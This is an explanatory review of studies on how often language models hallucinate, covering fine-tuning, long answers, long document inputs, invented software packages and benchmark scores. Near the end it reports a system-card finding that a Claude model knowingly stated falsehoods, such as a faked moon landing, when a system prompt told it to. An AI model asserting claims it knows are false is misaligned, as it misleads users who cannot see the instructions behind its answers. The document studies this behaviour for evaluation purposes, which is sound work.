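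In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same drop in accuracy in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

To test whether a habit of answering without knowledge explained the loss of accuracy, the researchers taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names like "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so such a habit should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. But after a million facts, the realistic names had lowered accuracy on held-out known facts by 39 points, and the codes by at most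 4. Names that mixed real fragments with code had an effect between the two.

Kaplan and colleagues explain that similar names have similar representations inside the network. Training the model to answer "Greece" for Bergadena also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, and the shift is larger the more the two representations overlap. This is convincing evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also gives a model a habit of inventing answers to questions it never learned to answer, because the test covered only facts the model had learned well.

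The loss is also avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for departing from an earlier copy's output probabilities, it learned almost as many new facts but lost only about two points on the old ones. Training only the attention layers also preserved the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all the test questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong and abstained on 41%, while the model trained on the original answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. The net score (right minus wrong) rose from −14 to 14, even though accuracy fell by about seven points. Both models were the same size and were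 trained on the same questions, so the improvement came from teaching the model to abstain.

### Whether larger models deteriorate faster in long answers

In a long answer, a model generates each claim based partly on the text it has already generated. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined how the error rate changes over the course of an answer in eleven models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. Three prompt sets covered biographies, general topics (LongFact++), and subjects from real conversations with chatbots (WildHallucinations). A Claude model split each answer into separate claims and checked whether web pages supported them.

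From these verdicts, Chakrabarti estimated the probability that a claim is unsupported at each position in an answer, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Two measures follow from it:

initial gap = p(0)

degradation = (p(1) − p(0)) / p(0)

The initial gap is the error rate at the start of an answer, and degradation is the relative rise in that rate by the end. On biographies, degradation was 39 times as large in the biggest Qwen3 model as in the second smallest. This comparison is the basis for the claim that bigger models are less reliable.

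To know how many errors an answer contains, readers need the end rate, which is the starting rate multiplied by one plus the degradation. The end rates and the rises in points in the table below are calculated from Chakrabarti's estimates.

| Model | LongFact++: start | Relative rise | Rise in points | End | WildHallucinations: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 | 72% | 89.0% | 92% |
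| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 | 57% | 65.6% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 | 49% | 58.8% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 | 42% | 49.8% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 | 34% | 53.6% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 | 28% | 45.0% | 85% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 31.9% | 39.7% | 13 | 45% | 62.7% | 91% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 136.7% | 19 | 32% | 51.2% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9% | 25.7% | 13 | 64% | 76.0% | 96% |
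| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 21 | 55% | 69.1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 79.5% | 20 | 46% | 45.4% | 87% |

On LongFact++, Qwen3-32B's error rate rises far more in relative terms than Qwen3-0.6B's, but it still ends at about 28%, compared with 72% for the smaller model. Each increase in model size lowers the error rate at both the start and the end. Among the Qwen3 models from 1.7B upwards, the rise in percentage points doesn't grow with size, and the relative rise grows because the starting rate is lower.

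Larger models have less of an advantage on WildHallucinations. Qwen3-32B starts well ahead of Qwen3-1.7B but loses most of its lead by the end, when their error rates are 85% and 88%. There were only 48 subjects, and the much better result for Qwen3-14B suggests that these figures are noisy. On all three sets of prompts, though, the largest model in each family ends with a lower error rate than the smallest, so the title is misleading if "reliability" means how many of a model's claims are true.

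A weak model also has less room to get worse. On biographies, Qwen3-1.7B starts with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so its rate can't rise by more than 11% in relative terms. This model is also at the low end of the 39-fold comparison. Qwen3-32B starts at 13.8%, so its rate can rise much more.

Odds have no such ceiling. In Chakrabarti's fitted slopes on LongFact++, the odds that a claim is unsupported increase by a factor of 1.5 over an answer from Qwen3-0.6B and 3.1 over one from Qwen3-32B. The ceiling therefore does not fully explain the larger model's faster deterioration on that set. On biographies, there is no consistent trend with model size, and the smallest Llama model has the steepest increase of all.

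### Whether one false claim leads to another

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. The relative risk is the probability of an unsupported claim after an unsupported one, divided by its probability after a supported one. The table uses only answers that contain both kinds of claim, so that topics on which a model makes only unsupported claims don't distort the result. The last column is calculated from the rounded probabilities.

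| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.4 |

The relative risk rises steadily with model size, but the ceiling on error rates affects it too. Qwen3-0.6B has a baseline error rate of 74%, so its relative risk could not be higher than 1.35. Measured by odds, nearly all of the increase is between the two smallest models. Qwen3-8B is less likely to make an error right after a false claim than Qwen3-0.6B is after a true one.

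These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. Two neighbouring claims may both concern an obscure part of someone's life, and a model that lacks information about it would probably get both wrong. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model from the same family alongside each model and compared their probabilities for every candidate token x:

δ(x) = log p(x), according to the model − log p(x), according to the stronger model

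The variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is high when the two models disagree much more about some tokens than about others. The intervention lowered this variance without changing the average disagreement. Across six models, it cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% when applied wherever the stronger model favoured a token that the weaker one underrated. For Qwen3-8B, the rate of unsupported claims fell from 35% to 13%. Raising the variance did not produce a similar reduction in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so disturbing the text does not by itself explain the effect.

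A second version of the experiment changed only the text between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the errors in the next claim, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Chakrabarti had selected cases in which that claim was false. Almost any change to the text could have made some of those claims true. After the intervention on Qwen3-8B, 61% to 67% of the next claims were still false, which is higher than the 50% error rate after a false claim shown for the same model in the table above.

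The interventions also require a stronger model at every step, and a developer who had one could use it to write the answer instead. Chakrabarti presents the results as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve, and chose the best setting for each model afterwards. The error rates at the start and end of answers do not depend on the stronger model, but they do depend on Claude's verdicts, which no human checked. The study also has a single author, and its models ran without explicit reasoning. The compounding of errors is plausible and appears in several tests, but the claim that it gets worse with model size needs independent confirmation.

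### Which facts benefit from size and data

A larger model memorises more of the facts in its training text and needs fewer repetitions to do so. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that the strongest models have little left to gain from memorising more, at least on well-documented facts. In a comparison of 13 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the benchmark. The benchmark differs from Kandpal and colleagues' questions, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs a quadrillion parameters to do well.

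A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. Many of the remaining errors in that study were failures of recall, especially for rare facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction. For example, a model might name the architect of a building but fail to name the building when asked what the architect designed. Models recovered a substantial fraction of these facts when they reasoned before answering. For some errors that look like missing knowledge, extra computation when answering may therefore help more than a larger model.

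More training data helps when it adds missing facts or repeats facts that appeared too rarely before. It also gives the model more to memorise, so a small model may get worse at recalling facts it had already learned.

A model can avoid hallucinating about facts missing from its training data by abstaining, but greater knowledge doesn't reliably make it abstain. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B were both less accurate on obscure subjects than on famous ones. As subjects became more obscure, GPT-4's hallucination rate nevertheless fell, which means it declined to answer more often, while Llama 2-70B's rate rose. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to size. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" is better evidence because it changed how often one model abstained without changing its size.

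## Experiments that vary the length of the input

A developer fixes a model's size and training data before release, but users decide how much text to give it. A lawyer might paste one contract into a chatbot or several hundred. Every model has a context window, the longest input it can accept, and some companies now advertise windows of a million tokens or more. The experiments in this section vary the length of the input without changing the context window.

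Most experiments that vary input length test whether a model stays faithful to the documents it is given, and several use invented facts so that the model can't rely on knowledge from training.

### Documents generated from known facts

To measure how often a model invents something, a researcher has to be sure that the documents don't contain it, which is hard with hundreds of real ones. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, gets around this by creating the facts before the documents. The method, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), works as follows:

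1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies and properties, and the relationships between them.
2. Templates turn the database into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The same agent can close a lease, file a report and receive an evaluation, so the documents fit together like a real company's records.
3. The program generates questions from the database, which already holds the answers.
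4. The model receives the whole collection in its prompt, and a program checks its replies against the database.

No language model writes the documents or grades the replies. Two of the resulting measures matter most here:

- Grounding is the share of questions about a single document that the model answers correctly, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease.
- Fabrication is the error rate on questions whose answer is absent. Some concern a person or company that appears nowhere in the collection, with a plausible name from the same pool as the real ones. Others concern a missing detail, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right replies are "Unknown" and "N/A".

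### Fabrication rates at three input lengths

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied this method to 35 open-weight models and processed 172 billion tokens. Roig ran the longer tests only on models with large enough context windows. The table uses each model's lowest fabrication rate across all the settings Roig tried. The last row is calculated from the individual rates.

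| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Lowest rate | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next) |
| Average for the 11 models tested at all three lengths | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

The second and third rows exaggerate the effect of length because the set of models changes. Five of the seven models that scored below 10% at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, were not tested at 200,000 tokens.

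The last row compares the same 11 models at every length. All of them fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, although one model's rate rose by less than a point. The change between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens is smaller. Of the 26 models tested at both lengths, 19 fabricated more and seven fabricated less, with a median rise of about four points.

Other things also change as the input gets longer. In Roig's 2025 study, the shortest collection had 110 documents and the longest had 637, and each came with its own questions. A larger collection contains more people and leases that a model could confuse with the absent ones. The results therefore show the effect of supplying more documents, which isn't quite the effect of length alone.

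### GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Next

Two models stood out in the 2025 study because one's performance collapsed and the other's appeared to improve. The table compares their fabrication rates in both studies.

| Model | Study | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 2025 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 2026 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2025 | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
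| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2026 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |

GLM-4.6's performance dropped sharply at 200,000 tokens in both studies. It also missed facts that were in the documents, with grounding of only 47% in the first study and 58% in the second. GLM-4.7's fabrication rate fell from 16% at 32,000 tokens to 10% at 128,000, then rose to 47% at 200,000. These two models may have a specific weakness at very long inputs rather than declining gradually as inputs get longer.

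Qwen3-Next's improvement is probably not real. The percentages in the 2025 study imply that its 32,000-token test had only 11 fabrication questions, each asked eight times, so a single question could move the rate by nine points. Roig also suspected that the test was too small. In a follow-up with four sets of 150 fabrication questions, Qwen3-Next's rate was 19.9%.

The paper lists the length of this follow-up as 32,000 tokens in one place and 128,000 in another. The follow-up used 2.64 billion input tokens for 96,000 questions, or about 27,500 per question, which is almost the same as in the main 32,000-token test and suggests that the shorter length is correct. If it is, the same model has scored 40.9%, 19.9% and 7.0% at the same length. Changing the questions and documents can apparently affect the score more than going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so small differences between lengths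 deserve little weight.

### Temperature, model family and size

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and developers often recommend this setting for factual work. Roig tested temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 on 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at a temperature above zero in 53% of the combinations, and Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

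The figures don't support that conclusion. Three of the four temperature settings were above zero, so one of those three would be best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. Zero was best in 47% of cases, far more than the 25% expected by chance. The differences were usually small. At 32,000 tokens, a model's overall accuracy typically varied by about two points between its best and worst temperatures.

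Temperature zero has a clear drawback with long inputs, because a model can get stuck repeating itself and fail to finish its answer. An unfinished answer is useless, though it isn't a hallucination. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its answers at temperature zero but only 2% at temperature one.

The choice of model matters far more, with fabrication at 32,000 tokens ranging from 1% to 78%. Roig reports that a model's family predicts its rate better than its size does. These are the rates for three families, with sizes in billions of parameters:

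- Llama 3.1: 40% (8B), 50% (70B), 27% (405B)
- Qwen 2.5: 26% (14B), 21% (32B), 21% (72B)
- Qwen3: 57% (4B), 27% (8B), 21% (14B), 21% (32B)

Among the smallest Qwen3 models, larger ones fabricate less, but the benefit stops at 14 billion parameters. Models in the same family can also differ widely, as GLM 4.5 fabricated on 1% of questions and GLM 4.7 on 16%. The later version of Qwen3 4B fabricated on 25% of questions, compared with 57% for the earlier version, which has the same number of parameters. This suggests that training can greatly reduce fabrication without a larger model.

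### Finding a fact and noticing its absence

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts, with grounding of 91% and 90%. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3% of the questions about absent information, while Llama fabricated answers to 50%. Good grounding therefore doesn't guarantee low fabrication, though the two often occur together. All seven models with fabrication below 10% had grounding above 90%.

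Finding a fact in the input is a different task from recognizing that it is absent. If a user asks what rent Marta Lindholm pays, the model can find her name in a lease and copy the number beside it. If the user asks about Marta Lindqvist, who isn't in the collection, no sentence states that she is missing, so the model has to infer this from the lack of a match anywhere. If it uses the closest match instead, it will confidently give Lindholm's rent.

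*AbsenceBench* (2025) provides some evidence that models have particular difficulty noticing missing text. Models received a document and a copy with parts removed, and had to identify what was missing. They did surprisingly badly, given that both versions were in the prompt. The proposed explanation is that a model's attention selects from text that is present, so it has nothing to select at a gap. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), putting placeholders at the gaps recovered much of the lost performance, but this requires someone to know where the gaps are.

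This can't fully explain fabrication, because GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both use attention but their fabrication rates differ about fifteenfold. Roig suspects that the better models were trained specifically to resist fabrication. That would fit the studies of network internals, in which researchers could change a model's tendency to abstain without changing its stored facts.

Newer models show the same split. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) made some questions about a passage unanswerable by removing their answers from a shared list. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had nearly identical accuracy, but their rates of answering the unanswerable questions differed by 42 percentage points. Seven of the eight open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, answered at least 87% of the unanswerable questions. Adding an explicit "none" option reduced these false answers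 in every model but made ten of the eleven models abstain more often on answerable questions.

### Possible causes of the increase with length

Length itself may weaken a model. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put a problem at the start of the input, a question at the end and filler in between. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its answers were 24% less accurate than with short inputs. Performance also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers prevented the model from attending to the filler.

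This is good evidence that length can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a model would invent an answer instead of declining. In the paper's example, 25,000 blank spaces led a model to abstain unnecessarily, replying that it could not determine the value of x3 although it had correctly restated the equations it needed. The effect also varied widely. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on one.

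*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found a similar shift towards "no" in more recent models. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 judged statements unprovable more often as proofs grew beyond ten steps, although half the statements were provable. This test varied the depth of the proof rather than the length of the input, but here too, models became more cautious as the task got harder.

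Competition from irrelevant text is a more promising explanation for fabrication. *FAB-Bench* (2026) attributes a decline in scores on its semiconductor document tests to "attention dilution", though it infers this from the scores themselves. In RIKER, a longer collection also contains more names similar to the absent one. Researchers could test whether these names contribute to fabrication by checking whether the invented answers belong to someone with a similar name.

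Training may contribute too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the model relied too heavily on supplied documents when its synthetic long training examples contained only questions about those documents. A model trained this way might learn to treat any long input as containing the answer. This could explain why models from different developers differ so much. However, the AliceAI test used general factual questions with distracting documents and didn't ask about absent entities.

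The errors that build up over a long answer, which Chakrabarti studied, probably matter little here because most RIKER answers are short.

Few tests change one thing at a time, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Cui and Sang (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, reviewed 11 benchmarks and found none that jointly controlled the task's position, the filler and the total length for reasoning tasks. Accuracy also doesn't always fall steadily as the input gets longer. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), it generally fell between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, but two Qwen3 models had a low point at 4,000 and partly recovered at 8,000.

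### Tests of commercial models

The two RIKER studies have the same author and method, and they use only invented business records in English. Neither tests OpenAI's GPT models, Claude or Gemini. Roig acknowledges that no one has replicated the findings with a different method.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) provide an independent comparison in *Not All Needles Are Found*. They inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and gave four models between 10% and 100% of the longest input each could accept. Their faithfulness score is 100% if a model fabricates nothing. The last two columns give results at full length under an ordinary prompt and under one that told the model to admit when the answer wasn't in the text.

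| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Faithfulness, all lengths / full length | Faithfulness at full length, ordinary / warned | Stated facts found at full length, ordinary / warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 86.5% / 86% | 86% / 86% | 99% / 97% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 74.1% / 73% | 73% / 90% | 89% / 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 175,000 | 83.2% / 78% | 78% / 77% | 68% / 67% |
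| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 86.7% / 84% | 84% / 87% | 99% / 97% |

Faithfulness at full length was at most about five points below the average, so none of these models collapsed as GLM-4.6 did. However, the average includes the full-length results, and Gemini's shortest input was already 100,000 tokens, so the comparison could miss an increase in fabrication at shorter lengths. The three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are smaller, cheaper versions, so the study does not show whether fabrication rises steeply in those companies' strongest models.

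The warning made ChatGPT-5-mini fabricate much less, but it also made the model miss many facts in the text. As with Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiments, much of the gain came from declining to answer more often in general. The warning hardly affected Gemini or Claude.

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, had larger commercial models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 all produced summaries with unsupported claims for more than 10% of the articles, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 13.6%. Rates were generally higher for longer articles. But Vectara allowed each summary to be up to a fifth as long as its article, so summaries of longer articles could contain more claims and had more chances to include a false one.

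## Comparisons of released models by size and version

A company's new model usually differs from its last in size, training data and post-training, so comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of scale. These comparisons do show whether the models people use are becoming more truthful, and in which respects.

### Early evidence that larger models did worse

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They attributed this to larger models reproducing the misconceptions in their training text more faithfully. However, they had selected many of the questions because GPT-3, the largest model in the study,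 got them wrong. The models also had little post-training.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Larger models and those with more post-training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. The study counted replies that strayed from the question as avoidance, so some of the drop in avoidance may come from newer models following instructions better rather than admitting ignorance less often.

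Later models have not followed this pattern. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer far more questions than the older o4-mini. Other companies' models also abstain at very different rates. AA-Omniscience gives the broadest view of these models because it reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately.

### Knowledge and guessing in November 2025

Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions for AA-Omniscience from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and to filter them. They tried each question on models from several leading companies to make sure the final set was hard, so a model with 39% accuracy on this test would do much better on everyday questions. When they ran a sample of models ten times each, the net scores hardly changed.

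Of the 36 models, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had a net score above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then overtook all three, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table shows five models from this period. The shares of wrong answers, and the net scores marked "about", are calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
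|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, answered far fewer correctly than either but also gave the fewest wrong answers in the table. It probably also had the lowest attempt rate in the study, 42% of questions, because its other figures imply a rate close to that.

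Jackson and colleagues examined size using open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. Accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with nine billion parameters, had a better net score than some larger models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models, a result the researchers attribute to Llama's fairly low hallucination rate of 51%.

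General ability also predicted net scores poorly. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a ranking based on many tests, but guessed so often that their net scores were poor. The best model varied by subject, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

A newer model can make fewer errors even if its hallucination rate stays the same. The Decoder reports a rate of 88% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The older model's accuracy was no higher than GPT-5's 39%, so it must have answered at least 54% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, although it was no more likely to abstain when it didn't have the right answer.

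Accuracy also affects which questions count towards the hallucination rate. A model that knows more gets wrong or declines only the harder questions, so the rates of a strong and a weak model are measured on different questions.

### The latest results

AA-Omniscience v1.1, the current version, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The table shows four of the leading models as Artificial Analysis listed them on 1 November 2026. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

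| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | at most 18% | at most 53% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |

Artificial Analysis names only the top three models on each measure, so the other figures are calculated. Fable 5.1's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Those errors make up 69% of the 32% of questions that it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is calculated from its hallucination rate and net score. The limits for Opus 5.5 and Argon are based on Opus 5.5 being outside the top three on accuracy and Argon being outside the top three on net score, assuming that all the rankings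 cover the same models.

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the list, but Carbon's net score is eight points higher. About one in four of Fable 5.1's answers are wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Argon makes few errors but leaves at least about half the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer loses k points, Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22k and Carbon about 59 − 5k, so they tie when k is roughly 0.53. With the half-point deduction that Jackson and colleagues suggested for a future version, the two would be almost level. Users who can easily check an answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for those who have to rely on the answer.

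AA-Omniscience also counts towards the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its accuracy score makes up 10% of the index, and one minus its hallucination rate another 5%. This is close to OpenAI's earlier proposal that the main leaderboards, not just specialised tests, should penalise errors.

However, the formula can lower a model's score when it replaces an abstention with a right answer. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions scores 6.8 + 5 × (1 − 22/32), or 8.36 points. With one more right answer and one fewer abstention, it scores 8.35, because the same 22 errors make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. The net score doesn't have this problem, since a right answer always adds a point.

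### Requests for software that doesn't exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether models notice when a programming request rests on a false premise. They wrote 270 requests that no programmer could fulfil and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests ask for something a theorem rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others name a package (ready-made code that programmers download) that nobody has published.

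A model passes if it refuses, points out the problem, or corrects a misspelled name and uses the real package. It fails if it writes the impossible code anyway, even after a warning. The hallucination rate here is the share of all such requests that a model fails. To catch models that refuse everything, the researchers added 91 similar requests that a programmer could fulfil. Only one of the 1,547 responses to these was a wrongful refusal.

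The table shows hallucination rates by model size. The last column covers only the invented names of packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust.

| Parameters | Models | Impossible in theory | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

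Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.002). The trend for invented names was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models learn to recognise what is impossible "but not what does not exist". The quoted part is slightly too strong, since the rate for invented names fell from 88% to 61%, but size clearly helped less there.

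The way models learn may explain the difference. Textbooks and web pages repeat famous impossibility results many times, so a larger model has a good chance of learning them, but hardly any text states that a particular package doesn't exist. To refuse such a request, a model has to recognize that the name is unfamiliar and treat that as a reason for doubt, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the name Michael Batkin. A name made of familiar parts may weaken that signal. On average, the models accepted 94% of the invented JavaScript packages but only 14% of misspelled names of real packages.

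When asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package, 16 of the 17 models responded as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. It hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. These errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to accept or invent.

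The evidence from individual model families is mixed. Dasu and colleagues consider OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B the cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe. Each hallucinated on 46% of the requests. But these models use only part of the network for each token, about 3.6 billion parameters in the smaller and 5.1 billion in the larger, so they are fairly similar in size by that measure. The researchers also ran the smaller model with its weights rounded to save memory and the larger one at full precision.

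Another pair in the same study suggests a bigger effect. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder hallucinated on 69% of the requests, and the 32-billion version on 37%. Both versions use all their parameters for every token, and the researchers rounded the weights of both. The newer Qwen3-Coder, with 30 billion parameters in total, hallucinated on 56%, more than the older 32-billion model. It uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, which may be part of the reason, but the result shows that a newer version isn't necessarily more truthful.

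MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, had the best result, hallucinating on 23% of all requests and on 31% of those with invented names, about half the average for large models. It reasons at length, which probably helped, but on 28 of the 361 prompts it used its entire output allowance without answering. Some of those prompts were requests it could have fulfilled. Reasoning did not help every model, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B also reasons before it answers but hallucinated on 68% of the requests.

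The wording of the request mattered as well. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone learning the language. Rates for requests that mentioned a deadline or a manager fell in between. Dasu and colleagues gave each request only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap. If the effect is real, a request that sounds like routine, approved work puts more pressure on a model than an openly urgent one.

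A Claude model labeled the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. All 17 models have open weights, so the study doesn't show whether the leading commercial models would do better.

### Claude models from one version to the next

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, includes several tests of truthfulness. Compared with earlier models, results improved on some of these tests and worsened on others.

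On questions from AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Answering more questions did not measurably improve its reliability, since its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's and within the margin of error. It scored higher than every other Claude model.

On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that it was more likely to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids, when a system prompt told it to. In its reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but complied, partly because it classed the request as "low-harm".

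This is a clear case of a model having the right information but not keeping to it. Some of the examples may be harmless, for instance if a company's chatbot plays a conspiracy theorist and its users know this. But users normally can't see the system prompt, so someone who asked a sincere question could be misinformed.

Claude's honesty on MASK has gone up and down before. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists 95.4% for that model, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. It describes the Mythos Preview result as a recovery from a decline in the two 4.6 models. A decline, a recovery and another decline are hard to explain by scale alone.

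On a test of questions with false premises, also covered in the digest, Mythos Preview responded honestly 80.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 76.0% and Haiku 4.5 56.7%. Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in 2025, so a model that is good at declining questions it can't answer can still be bad at rejecting false assumptions in questions.

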